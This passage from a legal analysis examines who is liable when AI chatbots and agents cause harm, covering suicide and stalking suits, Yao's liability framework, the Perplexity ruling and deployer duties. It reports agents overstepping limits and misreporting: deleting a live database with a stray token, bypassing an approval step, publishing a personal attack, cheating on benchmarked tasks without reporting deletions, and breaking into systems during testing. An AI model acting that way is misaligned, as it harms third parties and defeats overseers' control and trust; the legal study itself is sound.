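Courts have sometimes ruled that a customer's malicious misuse ends the maker's liability. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), the owner of the World Trade Center sued fertiliser makers over the 1993 bombing, arguing that they could have sold a less explosive product. A federal appeals court ruled for the makers because it thought they had no reason to foresee the attack and that the bombers' acts were a superseding cause.

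AI developers are in a weaker position than the fertiliser makers, because they study how criminals might use their models and design safeguards against it. A developer that tests for a particular misuse, finds that its safeguard fails and releases the model anyway cannot claim the misuse was a surprise. If courts counted every test against the company that ran it, developers might test less. Courts can reduce this problem by also counting a serious response to the results in the developer's favour.

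The measure of care in *Operational Agency* is its most useful part, and is close to what a court already asks about design. Its measure of foresight is riskier, because a model's written reasoning may mention a danger that nobody at the company had considered, which makes it poor evidence of what the company foresaw. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, a companion article also by Mukherjee and Chang (2026), argues that human and machine contributions can become too entangled to separate, and that strict liability or no-fault schemes should then replace the inquiry into causes. That would be unnecessary in the workshop fire, where the log shows the user's order, any warning and the override.

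### Suits over deaths by suicide

The chatbot cases test these rules in situations in which the user was the person who died. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, or held that a defendant had no duty to prevent it unless the defendant had custody of the person, as a hospital does.

In April 2023, Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, began using Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Garcia alleges that he became dependent on the app, grew attached to one of the characters, and withdrew from family life and school. He died by suicide in February 2024. She sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, which had since licensed the company's technology.

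In *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the defendants asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. Judge Anne Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and let most of the others proceed. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling contains no findings about what caused Sewell's death.

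Judge Conway's ruling on product liability separated design from content. Courts do not generally treat ideas, words or images as products, which is why the makers of violent video games have won similar cases. Garcia objected to what the characters said, but also to the lack of age checks and reporting tools, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from design defects of this kind. That distinction may be hard to maintain at trial, because a chatbot's design affects people mainly through its words.

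Garcia argued that the company owed a duty of care because its control over the app was comparable to custody of her son. Judge Conway found no authority for that argument and relied instead on a broader Florida rule that a person who creates a foreseeable risk of harming others, and is in a position to control it, must take precautions. The court also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

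The ruling matters for misuse because the defendants could not get the case dismissed just by arguing that Sewell had harmed himself. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats it as extending to AI the design-based approach that courts had applied to social media. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early wins like this may give plaintiffs false hope about the outcome of such cases. In January 2026, before any trial, the parties told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle, and a settlement does not establish liability.

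OpenAI has directly invoked misuse as a defense in the case over Adam Raine's death. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, his parents say that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam, and that his death was the predictable result of "deliberate design choices". For the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the most startling allegation is that OpenAI had the technical ability to detect such a crisis and intervene but did not use it. If the family proves this, they will also have strong evidence that a safer design was feasible.

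OpenAI denies that it caused the death. Its formal answer, quoted by Futurism, attributes the harm at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. As PC Gamer reports, the company says its usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. It also says he violated its terms by getting around its safeguards.

A use can be foreseeable even if it breaks the terms. A company that forbids something in writing has thought of it, so the policy on self-harm helps the family's case on foreseeability more than OpenAI's. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT repeatedly told Adam to seek help. This suggests that the safeguards were working and that he kept ignoring them, but a jury could ask why the conversations continued if the system detected the danger that often.

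OpenAI has a better argument on causation. Adam's parents would have to persuade a jury that a safer design would probably have saved him. If he was already at risk before he used ChatGPT, as the company says, jurors might conclude that he would have died anyway.

Many other families are making similar claims. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about self-harm. Coordination puts related cases before one judge but does not decide who is at fault. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that families were still pursuing their claims there on 1 December 2026.

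### Users who harm other people

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused, Phoenix Ikner, about the place, timing and weapon. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, is suing OpenAI, which denies wrongdoing (Fortune, 2026). Her family's lawyers argue that Ikner's conversations, read together, should have warned the company that he was planning an attack, possibly at his own university (CyberScoop).

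OpenAI answered this kind of argument when it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a woman's suit over the FSU shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

A developer can foresee that some of its many users will ask for help with violence, and that is enough to require reasonable safeguards in the design. It is much harder to foresee that a particular user will attack people. A duty to report him would normally arise only if the developer knew something about him, and the developer would have to monitor private conversations and risk reporting innocent people. A claim based on the design avoids that difficulty, but the plaintiff must still prove that a refusal would have made a difference, since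 the user could have looked for the same information elsewhere.

Under the doctrine of negligent entrustment, a person or company is liable for supplying something to someone they know, or have reason to know, is likely to use it dangerously. The standard example is lending a car to a drunk friend. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a shop sold a rifle to a man who had been drinking heavily, and he shot his former girlfriend. Florida's supreme court held that she could sue the shop, even though the shooting was a crime. The shop should have refused the sale because a drunk buyer might misuse the gun, so it could not treat the shooting as an unrelated act.

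In Edelson PC's complaint *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a woman says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT while stalking her. Her first claim is negligent entrustment. She told the court he had just left a mental health facility and would use ChatGPT again to plan threats and violence. A San Francisco judge ordered that his account stay blocked and that OpenAI give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The judge granted this as emergency protection and did not find OpenAI liable.

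The doctrine fits an online account imperfectly because it developed around physical objects such as cars and guns. But the case against an AI company is stronger in one respect, because OpenAI can suspend an account at any time, while a shop cannot take back a rifle after learning that the buyer is dangerous. Much will therefore depend on when OpenAI knew of the danger. OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it first learned of the situation, but the woman's lawyer says the company had refused to act for months.

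The killing of Suzanne Adams raises the question of whether a user's crime was independent of the product. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself. A state suit concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a federal suit concerns whether it contributed to his (Daily Journal, 2026). The federal plaintiff alleges that OpenAI's design worsened Soelberg's delusions and led him towards violence. If a jury believed that, his crime would not be independent of the product, and OpenAI would have trouble calling it a superseding cause. So far the federal judge has decided only that the two cases can run at the same time, refusing to stay or dismiss the federal suit in favour of the state one (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*).

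### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they coordinated the suits and share the same lawyers. Florida had brought a similar case in June, which NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* calls the first suit by a state against the company over the chatbot's alleged shortcomings.

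The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was harmful. Their examples include dangerous medical advice, encouragement of delusions, and help with violence or suicide. They also say that users can easily get around some of ChatGPT's safeguards. Iowa has added a separate claim about how the company tests autonomous agents. No court has ruled on whether these allegations are true.

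Misuse is a less natural defence to a deception claim than to an injury claim. If OpenAI told parents that a product was safe when it knew otherwise, the statement was misleading whether or not a particular child later broke the terms of use. But if users often got past the safeguards and OpenAI knew, the states have better evidence that its promises were false, and injured people have better evidence that it should have foreseen the misuse.

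### What differences between models can prove

Plaintiffs can also compare one company's models with another's. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat while completing ordinary tasks, across 25 scenarios and 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

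Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, or crossing a boundary along the way. In one test, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The request was ordinary, so a developer could not blame the user for misuse. This is close to version B of the workshop fire, where the man asked only for a warm room and the agent overrode the limit on its own.

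The figures are useful evidence of foreseeability. A developer that had seen its model cheat in more than half of the runs could hardly claim that it did not expect the model to cross boundaries in real use. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) raises the concern that the same habit could do more damage where more is at stake. The results are weaker evidence for accidents before December 2026, unless the developer had found the same behaviour in its own tests.

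The low scores are weaker evidence that a safer design was feasible. They show that developers can build capable agents that rarely cheat in these tests. But a reasonable alternative has to be a realistic substitute, and Google sells its Flash models as fast and cheap. A jury would need to know how much slower or more expensive the safer model would have been for users. It would also need some reason to think that the safer model would have left the heater alone, which a low average across 25 scenarios does not provide. The neighbour's expert could test this by giving both models the man's exact instruction several hundred times, with the same tools, and counting how often each one overrode the limit.

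Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs, which suggests that the company could do much better than the earlier model's 62.8 per cent. In federal courts, however, a plaintiff generally cannot use an improvement made after his injury to prove that the earlier product was defective. The rule exists so that companies are not afraid to improve their products. The plaintiff can use the improvement to show that a safer design was feasible, but only if the company disputes this.

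For malicious users, Gray Swan's tests of safeguards against misuse are more relevant. They measure how often attempts to get forbidden help with chemical or biological weapons succeed. In the chemical test, 1.4 per cent of attempts succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent against Gemini 4 Neon. No developer can promise that its safeguards will stop everyone, and the law of design defects does not require that. But a developer whose safeguards fail four times as often as a competitor's would have to explain why it could not have matched the competitor's rate.

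## When the agent's act is treated as the user's

So far the man in the workshop fire has been liable only for his own carelessness. His neighbour might also argue that the agent's act counts as the man's own, so that he owes the $100,000 even if his order was sensible. This would be a form of vicarious liability, which judges developed for people who work for others and which only partly fits an AI agent.

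### Employees, contractors and frolics

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of the job, even if the employer was careful. If a restaurant's delivery driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the restaurant as well as the driver. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer").

A family that hires an independent contractor, such as a removal firm, usually owes nothing if the firm's lorry hits the cyclist. Courts distinguish contractors from employees mainly by control. An employer can tell the worker how to do the job, while a client asks for a result and leaves the method to the contractor. But a client who carelessly hires an incompetent contractor can be liable for that choice, and a client who orders inherently dangerous work, such as blasting, is often liable if the contractor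 does it carelessly.

An employer is also not liable if the employee was on business of his own. The usual phrase for this, "a frolic of his own", comes from the English case *Joel v Morison* (1834), in which a servant driving his master's cart knocked down a pedestrian, apparently after going out of his way to see a friend. The judge told the jury that the master would be liable if the servant made the detour while on the master's business, but not if he was on a frolic of his own. The jury found for the pedestrian.

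In all these situations the victim can sue the person who did the damage. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains that only a legal person can owe duties or pay damages, so nobody can sue an AI agent. If a court excuses a user because the agent chose the method, as it may excuse a client whose contractor chose the method, the victim has to find another defendant.

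The commentary to the American Law Institute's Restatement of agency law, published in 2006, says that a computer program cannot be an agent in the legal sense and is only an instrument of the person using it. That was a natural view of the software of the time, which did not plan its own steps toward a goal.

Some commentators would treat the software more like staff. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, whom Willison (2026) quotes in *AI and Liability*, argue that "AI agents are agents of the person or organization that deploys them". They were writing about a German ruling that held Google liable for errors in its AI-written search summaries. A company that hired people to write the summaries would be responsible for their mistakes, and Schneier and Sanders see no reason to excuse it for using software instead.

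Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, prefers the law on dogs as a model for AI liability, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026). At common law, the keeper of a wolf is liable for any attack, but a dog's owner is liable without proof of carelessness only if he had reason to know that the dog was dangerous. Many states now have stricter statutes for dogs. If courts applied the common-law dog rule to AI, a user whose agent had already overridden one safety limit would be much more exposed to liability if it did so again, because the user would have had reason to know of the danger.

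### Yao's questions for the log

Yao keeps the employment rules but applies them to one harmful step at a time. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on what it takes for people to do something together. Each person's plan has to include the other's part, each has to adjust to what the other does, and both have to know this. Yao doesn't think AI systems can share a plan in that sense, but users often behave as though they do, and so supervise them less.

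Yao distinguishes three types of interaction, one of which can run in two directions.

| Interaction | Example | Borrowed rule | Who should mainly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use: the user controls every step | A text editor | Ordinary product liability | The maker, if the tool was defective |
| Collaboration: the user sets the goal and the agent picks the steps | The Davos sponsorship | Independent contractor | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or approved the step |
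| Collaboration: the AI advises and a person acts | A legal brief citing invented cases | A professional's duty to check advice | Depends on whether the system showed how uncertain it was |
| Autonomous drift: the agent pursues an aim nobody gave it | A companion chatbot that moves towards encouraging self-harm | Frolic | The developer, without proof of carelessness |

The brief in the third row comes from *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), where lawyers filed citations ChatGPT had made up and kept defending them after others questioned whether the cases existed. Yao would put most of the blame on the lawyers if the system had labelled the citations as unverified. The developer would be more exposed to liability if the system had presented them as cases retrieved from a database.

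To classify a harmful step, a court would put four questions to the interaction log:

- Did a person give the agent an overall goal?
- Does a chain of stated sub-goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, in the ordinary sense of a means to an end?
- Was the step within the agent's stated capabilities and the permissions it had?
- Was the step high-risk, and did the agent take it without asking for confirmation? A step is high-risk if it is irreversible, affects third parties, has legal consequences or falls outside the user's normal environment.

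If the chain is intact but the user never authorised the step, the contractor rule applies. If there is no chain, or the agent took up a new aim, Yao treats the step as a frolic. The answer about high-risk steps determines whether the agent should have stopped to ask, not which category applies.

The question about permissions can be harder than it looks. In April 2026, a coding agent was working on a test system at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes how the agent had a problem with its login credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live customer database. The backups were deleted too. The deletion took about nine seconds and required no confirmation.

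The agent broke the written safety rules PocketOS had given it, but the token it used was valid for deleting live data. Whether the deletion was within the agent's permissions therefore depends on whether a court looks at the rules or the access. The rules are better evidence of what the company wanted, while the access is better evidence of how carefully someone had set up the system.

### The Davos sponsorship and the published attack

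Sebastian Heyneman asked his agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos, and while he slept it agreed to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs. Buying a sponsorship is a recognisable way of getting access to an event, so the harmful step can be traced to his goal. Yao therefore applies the contractor rule. Heyneman had not chosen whom the agent contacted, what it offered or how it negotiated, and a general request for meetings doesn't authorise a five-figure payment.

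On this view, the developer, the deployer or the supplier of the agent's tools could be liable for letting the agent make financial commitments without a spending cap or a request for approval. Heyneman's share of the liability would rise if he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to sign contracts or spend money.

That division seems fair, but it might never help him, because he lost only money and American courts often reject negligence and product liability claims for purely financial losses. Contract law might protect him better, since he could argue that he never owed the sponsorship fee. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every state has adopted, software can form a contract even if nobody reviews the terms. If American law applied, the organisers could say that his software had accepted their offer. He would reply that he had never authorised the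 agent to spend anything, and that they should have checked before relying on such an expensive promise.

The other case involves a stranger, a software maintainer named Shambaugh. In February 2026 he reported that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack on him after its contribution to a project was rejected. The agent's operator had reportedly told it to find bugs, propose fixes, respond to activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, and write blog posts. The operator gave it few further prompts and did not read the attack before it was published.

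Yao divides this into stages. Setting the agent to work was ordinary delegation. Turning a rejection into a personal attack looks like drift, because the operator had not asked for that. Publishing the attack without review raises the question of whether the system should have required approval first. The operator's liability would depend on how much freedom he had knowingly given the agent and whether he ignored warning signs. The developer or deployer might be primarily liable if the system could publish harmful claims about people without a check. Shambaugh would also have to show that the post contained a false statement of fact, since a harsh opinion is not defamation.

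The attack could just as easily count as an intact chain, because the operator wanted the agent's fixes accepted, and publicly shaming the person who rejected one is a nasty way of pursuing that goal. The label makes little difference to the operator, since both the contractor rule and the frolic rule release him from liability for the agent's act and leave him liable only for his own carelessness. It matters more to the developer, who is liable for a frolic without proof of carelessness. A developer would therefore want the log to show every harmful step as a means to the user's goal, which gives courts another reason to be wary of the explanations the model records for its actions.

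### What a careful agent would have to do

Yao turns the analysis into a "Reasonable Agent" standard, which despite its name is a set of duties for the companies. Before any high-risk step, the agent must describe the step and get the user's approval. When it gives advice, it must show its sources and how uncertain it is. During long tasks, it must periodically check that it is still pursuing what the user wanted. Whoever controls the system must keep a tamper-evident log.

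Some coding agents ask permission before they edit files or run commands. Yao points out that these checks guard against technical risks, and that a contract, a payment or an accusation against a named person may not trigger them. A company that already builds such checks would find it hard to argue that it could not add one for large payments.

A user can turn off many of these checks by choosing autonomous mode. Yao treats this as a new decision by the user, which the log records. If the system explained the risks and the user gave up control over a specific kind of action, that choice may increase the user's share of the fault or even support a defence of assumption of risk. It doesn't give the agent unlimited authority. For example, someone who lets an agent "send replies autonomously" has not agreed to let it invent accusations about other people.

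When a stranger sues, the user's choice to run an agent in autonomous mode is evidence of how careful the user was. A user who lets an agent publish on a public website for weeks without reading any of the posts is much easier to call negligent than one who lets it do something harmless, such as sorting holiday photographs overnight. The company also chose to offer the setting, and Yao notes that a single permission request at set-up does little good once an agent has been running for a long time.

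The duty to keep logs addresses a conflict of interest, because the company most likely to be sued usually holds the best evidence. Yao would let courts treat a missing or selective log as evidence of a defective design, or make the company disprove the victim's account. This goes beyond present law. In federal courts, judges can generally tell jurors to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if a party meant to deprive the other side of them. A company that never recorded the agent's actions has not lost any records, so it might do better than one that kept careful records of its mistakes, an advantage that Yao's rule would remove.

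Nobody has yet tested the standard in court. Yao accepts that it could fail in practice, because users may approve requests out of habit and warnings about uncertainty may overload them.

### Whether the contractor comparison leaves victims unpaid

When a removal firm hits a cyclist, excusing the client from liability does little harm, because the firm has a business, assets and usually insurance. An AI agent has none of these, so Yao puts the developer or deployer in the contractor's place. But the victim may have to prove that one of them was careless or sold a defective product. If the developer, deployer and user all behaved reasonably, the victim gets nothing.

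Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has warned that sometimes nobody would be liable for harm an AI system causes. Developers do not yet know how to make these systems fully reliable, so one could follow the best available methods and still release an agent that does serious damage. If a human worker had done the same thing deliberately, the worker would be liable, and often the employer too. Stan (*When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, 2026) found the same uncertainty about liability after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations during testing without any human telling them to.

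Yao concedes that the framework, which identifies who should be responsible, doesn't ensure that the victim is paid if that party has no money or the loss is too large. Yao suggests strict liability, compulsory insurance or a compensation fund for those cases.

If the contractor rule were the only rule, users might also reduce their liability by giving vaguer instructions. A user who says "remove the first person on the waiting list" has chosen the method and is responsible for it, but one who says "get me into the class, I don't want to know how" has left the method to the agent.

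The user is still liable for his own wrongs, because the rule only stops the victim from holding him liable for the agent's. A jury could find that he was careless to give such an order to an agent with access to other people's bookings, or to run the agent again after it had overstepped once. The exception for inherently dangerous work would also help the victim in some cases.

These answers are more convincing when the user is an individual than when it is a business. Suppose a shop replaces its clerk with an agent, and the agent cheats a customer. If the clerk had done this in the course of the job, the shop would have been liable even if it had trained and supervised her well. Under the contractor comparison, the customer would have to show that the shop was careless. Schneier and Sanders rightly object to letting the shop reduce its liability by replacing staff with software.

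Under the control test, an AI agent also resembles an employee more often than Yao allows. The test in employment law is whether the employer has the right to control the work, even if he never uses it. A business can usually rewrite an agent's instructions, restrict its tools or stop it halfway through a task, which is more control than a client has over a removal firm. A private user can do some of this too, but it would be harsh to hold him liable for every mistake as if he were an employer, because he has no business that can spread the cost and may not know how the agent works.

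### Who "accesses" a website

In August 2026 a federal appeals court had to decide whether an agent's visits to a website were the acts of its user or of the company that made it. The case, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), concerned Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Comet runs on the user's computer and has an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user tells the Assistant to find and buy something on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

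Amazon told Perplexity before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's agents were not welcome. A signal from Comet showing that an agent was active would have made the agents easier to block, but Perplexity chose not to send one. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. In March 2026 the trial judge, who had indicated that the decision was close, ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant off Amazon's site while the case continued.

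The federal Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned that order on 4 August. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the hacking law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without permission, and that "whoever" means a person. He described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court therefore had to decide who was using the tool to access Amazon's computers, and it concluded on the evidence before it that the user was. Perplexity received screenshots and returned instructions, but its servers never communicated directly with Amazon's.

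Amazon had argued that the Assistant acts autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers, so its acts should count as Perplexity's. Amazon relied on a 2016 case in which the same court held a company liable for sending messages through Facebook users' accounts after Facebook had told it to stop. Smith replied that the earlier decision had assumed, without discussing the point, that the company accessed Facebook.

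The hacking law is mainly a criminal statute, and courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The judges also worried that Amazon's argument could make ordinary shoppers criminals for helping Perplexity gain access. The ruling was partly meant to protect those shoppers, so it would be odd to use it to make them liable for much else.

The court ruled only on whether Amazon was likely to win on this point, and said the answer might change if evidence showed that Perplexity had more control over the Assistant. It expressly did not decide whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including tort claims. Amazon can still use its terms of service to control what its own customers do. The case went back to the trial court.

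Calling the agent a tool may help the company less against a tort claim than against a hacking claim. A toolmaker is not guilty of burglary when someone uses its tool to break in, but it has to pay if the tool is defective and injures someone. Perplexity had argued that the Assistant has no intent apart from what the user directs. A developer that makes this argument to escape a hacking claim also makes it easier for an injured person to describe the agent as a product.

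The ruling's logic is harder to apply when the user orders a lawful result and the agent breaks in to get it. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) agrees that a person does the accessing, but says it is hard to work out which person. It reports a general view that the recent break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models probably did not violate the hacking law, partly because no human had decided to break in. The Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm made a similar point to a Senate subcommittee about two months after the ruling. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, Ohm thinks hacking laws written around a person's intentional access are poorly suited to agents, though he does not regard agents as independent of their creators.

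In the gym case, for example, an American court that followed the Ninth Circuit would treat the man as the one who accessed the booking system. But he had not intended to remove anyone, so he might not have broken the hacking law, and the company behind the agent might not have either. The customer who lost the place would then have to rely on negligence or another claim that does not require intent.

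### California's ban on blaming the AI

In California, developers, deployers and users cannot defend a civil claim by saying that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. The statute, AB 316, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used the AI. The governor approved it in October 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026.

*AB 316* (2025), a bill analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, mentions Air Canada's attempt to avoid responsibility for its website's chatbot. The chatbot had given a customer wrong information about a discount, and the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it.

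TechNet, an industry group, objected that the bill risked imposing strict liability for any harm associated with AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered that the bill did not change the basis for liability and only removed a theoretical defence that nobody seemed to have used in California and that probably would have failed.

The statute leaves other defences alone. A defendant can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. In practice, a developer barred from arguing that the agent acted on its own can easily make a similar argument by saying that no careful company could have predicted what the agent did. The committee's analysis suggests that legislators wanted to stop defendants from basing that kind of argument on an agent's autonomy, so courts will have to decide how much of it is still allowed.

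AB 316 applies to users as well as companies, so it may conflict with Yao's frolic rule, though less than it seems to. The frolic rule releases the user because the agent pursued an aim of its own, which resembles the defence that AB 316 forbids. But the statute only removes a defence and doesn't create a claim, so a victim in California still has to show that the user was careless, or that some other rule makes the user liable for the agent's act. If there is no such rule, the user doesn't need the frolic argument.

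### "The man who wielded the hammer"

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, took a similar position at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026. Asked about an OpenAI agent that hacked a government website in Australia, he said he would resist describing AI systems as agents that "break loose" or "have wills and desires of their own", according to Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (2026). He said the audit trails in many of these incidents show that someone had instructed the system to do what it did, and concluded that "the man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct."

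The hammer comparison works well for an act instruction, as in Ferguson's joke about a man who tells his computer to hack a website and is horrified when it does. It works less well for a goal instruction, because a hammer can't be given a goal and left to work out the steps. Written rules prohibited what the PocketOS agent did. In the Anthropic incidents that Techdirt describes, some of the prompts included a statement that the models were inside a simulation, when a configuration error had connected them to real systems. Those prompts explain why the models broke into the systems, but they didn't contain an instruction to do so.

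"The man" is also ambiguous. In the Perplexity case he would be the shopper, but in the security tests OpenAI and Anthropic had built the models and were also giving the instructions. Brinsa separates what the developer set up, what the deployer connected and what the user asked for. In Brinsa's example, a user who wants a draft reply asks an agent to resolve a customer's complaint. The deployer has connected the agent to customer records and email, and the developer has set it to send messages without confirmation. If the agent sends out private information, all three have contributed to the disclosure.

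Ferguson's record suggests he would not blame developers for everything their customers do. In 2024, as an ordinary commissioner, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. According to Brinsa, he thought the provider of a product with lawful uses should be liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use the product to break the law. The FTC set aside the Rytr order in December 2025.

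His remarks in Austin don't bind courts, but they may still affect what companies do. Five days later a senior FTC official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan expects businesses to need permanent records of who authorised each task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. If businesses keep these records for the FTC, injured people will be able to ask for them too.

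### The neighbour's claim in versions A and B

In version A, the man ordered the agent to override the heater's limit. He chose the method, so the override counts as his act under every approach described here. An employer who orders a worker to disable a safety device is responsible for disabling it, and so is someone who uses a tool to disable one. The neighbour would still have to show that a reasonable person would have recognised the danger. If the neighbour can show this, the man is liable, and in California he could not defend himself by saying that the agent acted on its own. The companies may also be liable, because the user's responsibility does not excuse a company that supplied a defective product.

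Version B, in which the man said only "keep it at 25 degrees whatever it takes", depends much more on the comparison. Yao's questions are fairly easy to answer. The man set a goal, and overriding the limit was a means of reaching it. Whether the agent had permission depends on how the deployer set it up and whether the man changed the settings. The override endangered the house next door, so the contractor rule applies, and the agent should have asked for confirmation first but did not.

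Suppose a jury decides that the man was 10 per cent at fault for his wording and the companies 90 per cent, in a state where each party pays only its own share. The second column shows what he would owe the neighbour, and the third shows what he would owe if the jury thought his order was entirely reasonable.

| How the court treats the agent | Man 10 per cent at fault | Man not at fault |
|---|---|---|
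| As an employee doing the job | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| As an independent contractor | $10,000 | Nothing |
| As an employee on a frolic | $10,000 | Nothing |
| As a tool | $10,000 | Nothing |

Only the employee comparison changes the result. A caretaker who disabled a safety limit to keep a room warm would still be doing his job, though badly, so his employer would have to pay. If the agent were treated as the man's employee, the man would have to pay the neighbour and could then try to recover the money from the companies. That would protect the neighbour if the companies had no money, but it would make a private user cover the harm done by a product he could not inspect. Evidence that the man knew the heater could not reach 25 degrees within its limit would be a better reason to hold him liable, because the neighbour could then treat version B much like version A.

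## The deployer's share and the contracts that move it

In version B of the workshop fire, the agent could override the heater's limit because the deployer had connected the agent to that control. The developer had built a general-purpose model and did not know the heater existed. The man knew about the heater but may never have seen the setting that let the agent change its limit. A claim against the deployer would therefore focus on how it set up the agent and what it told the man.

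### What the deployer decides

A deployer decides what an agent can access and whether it can only read information or also change and delete it. IMDA's list of what deployers control also includes extra safeguards, human oversight procedures and rules on how people may use the system. A business that buys a finished product can adjust less than one that commissions its own, but either can decide not to use an agent for a dangerous job.

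The neighbour's lawyer would ask for the records of these decisions. For a home-control agent, they might show the following.

| Decision | Evidence of care | Evidence of carelessness |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent can change the room temperature but not the safety limit | The agent has every permission, because that was the default |
| Spending | Purchases above $50 need the customer's approval | The agent can charge the customer's card without limit |
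| Confirmation | The software blocks an override until the customer approves it | A written instruction tells the agent to ask, but it can act anyway |
| Monitoring | Staff get an alert when a heater passes its limit | Staff read the logs only after a complaint |
| Promises | The advertising tells customers which jobs to supervise | The advertising says the agent can safely run all night |

The difference in the confirmation row matters because agents do not always follow written instructions. Members of IMDA's working group heard about a coding agent that had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to approve the release. He was off work in another time zone, so the agent bypassed the approval step and released the fix. A deployer that relies on an approval step like this has weak evidence of care if it could have used a technical block.

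Spending limits matter partly because a court may hold a business to a deal its software made. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore case that IMDA discusses, a cryptocurrency exchange had failed to update its security credentials, and the resulting glitch led a trading firm's program to sell at about 250 times the market rate. The court refused to undo the trades as mistakes because the programmer had not known about the error when he wrote the program. A dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader would have recognised the price as an error. That program followed fixed rules. It is unclear how either test would apply to an agent that makes a deal nobody had considered, but a spending limit protects the business under both.

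The man sees only his own heater, but a deployer that monitors its agents can see whether they have overridden limits in other customers' homes. If they have, it will struggle to argue that the fire was unforeseeable. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors may treat even unexpected behaviour as a foreseeable result of poor safeguards, and advises deployers to document their controls. Those documents can also hurt a deployer, for example if a memo warned about overrides and the company still left the agent able to make them.

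A deployer's promises can create liability even when its product has lawful uses. Andrew Ferguson of the FTC dissented in the Rytr case. But Brinsa notes that he supported the case the agency brought the same day against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do.

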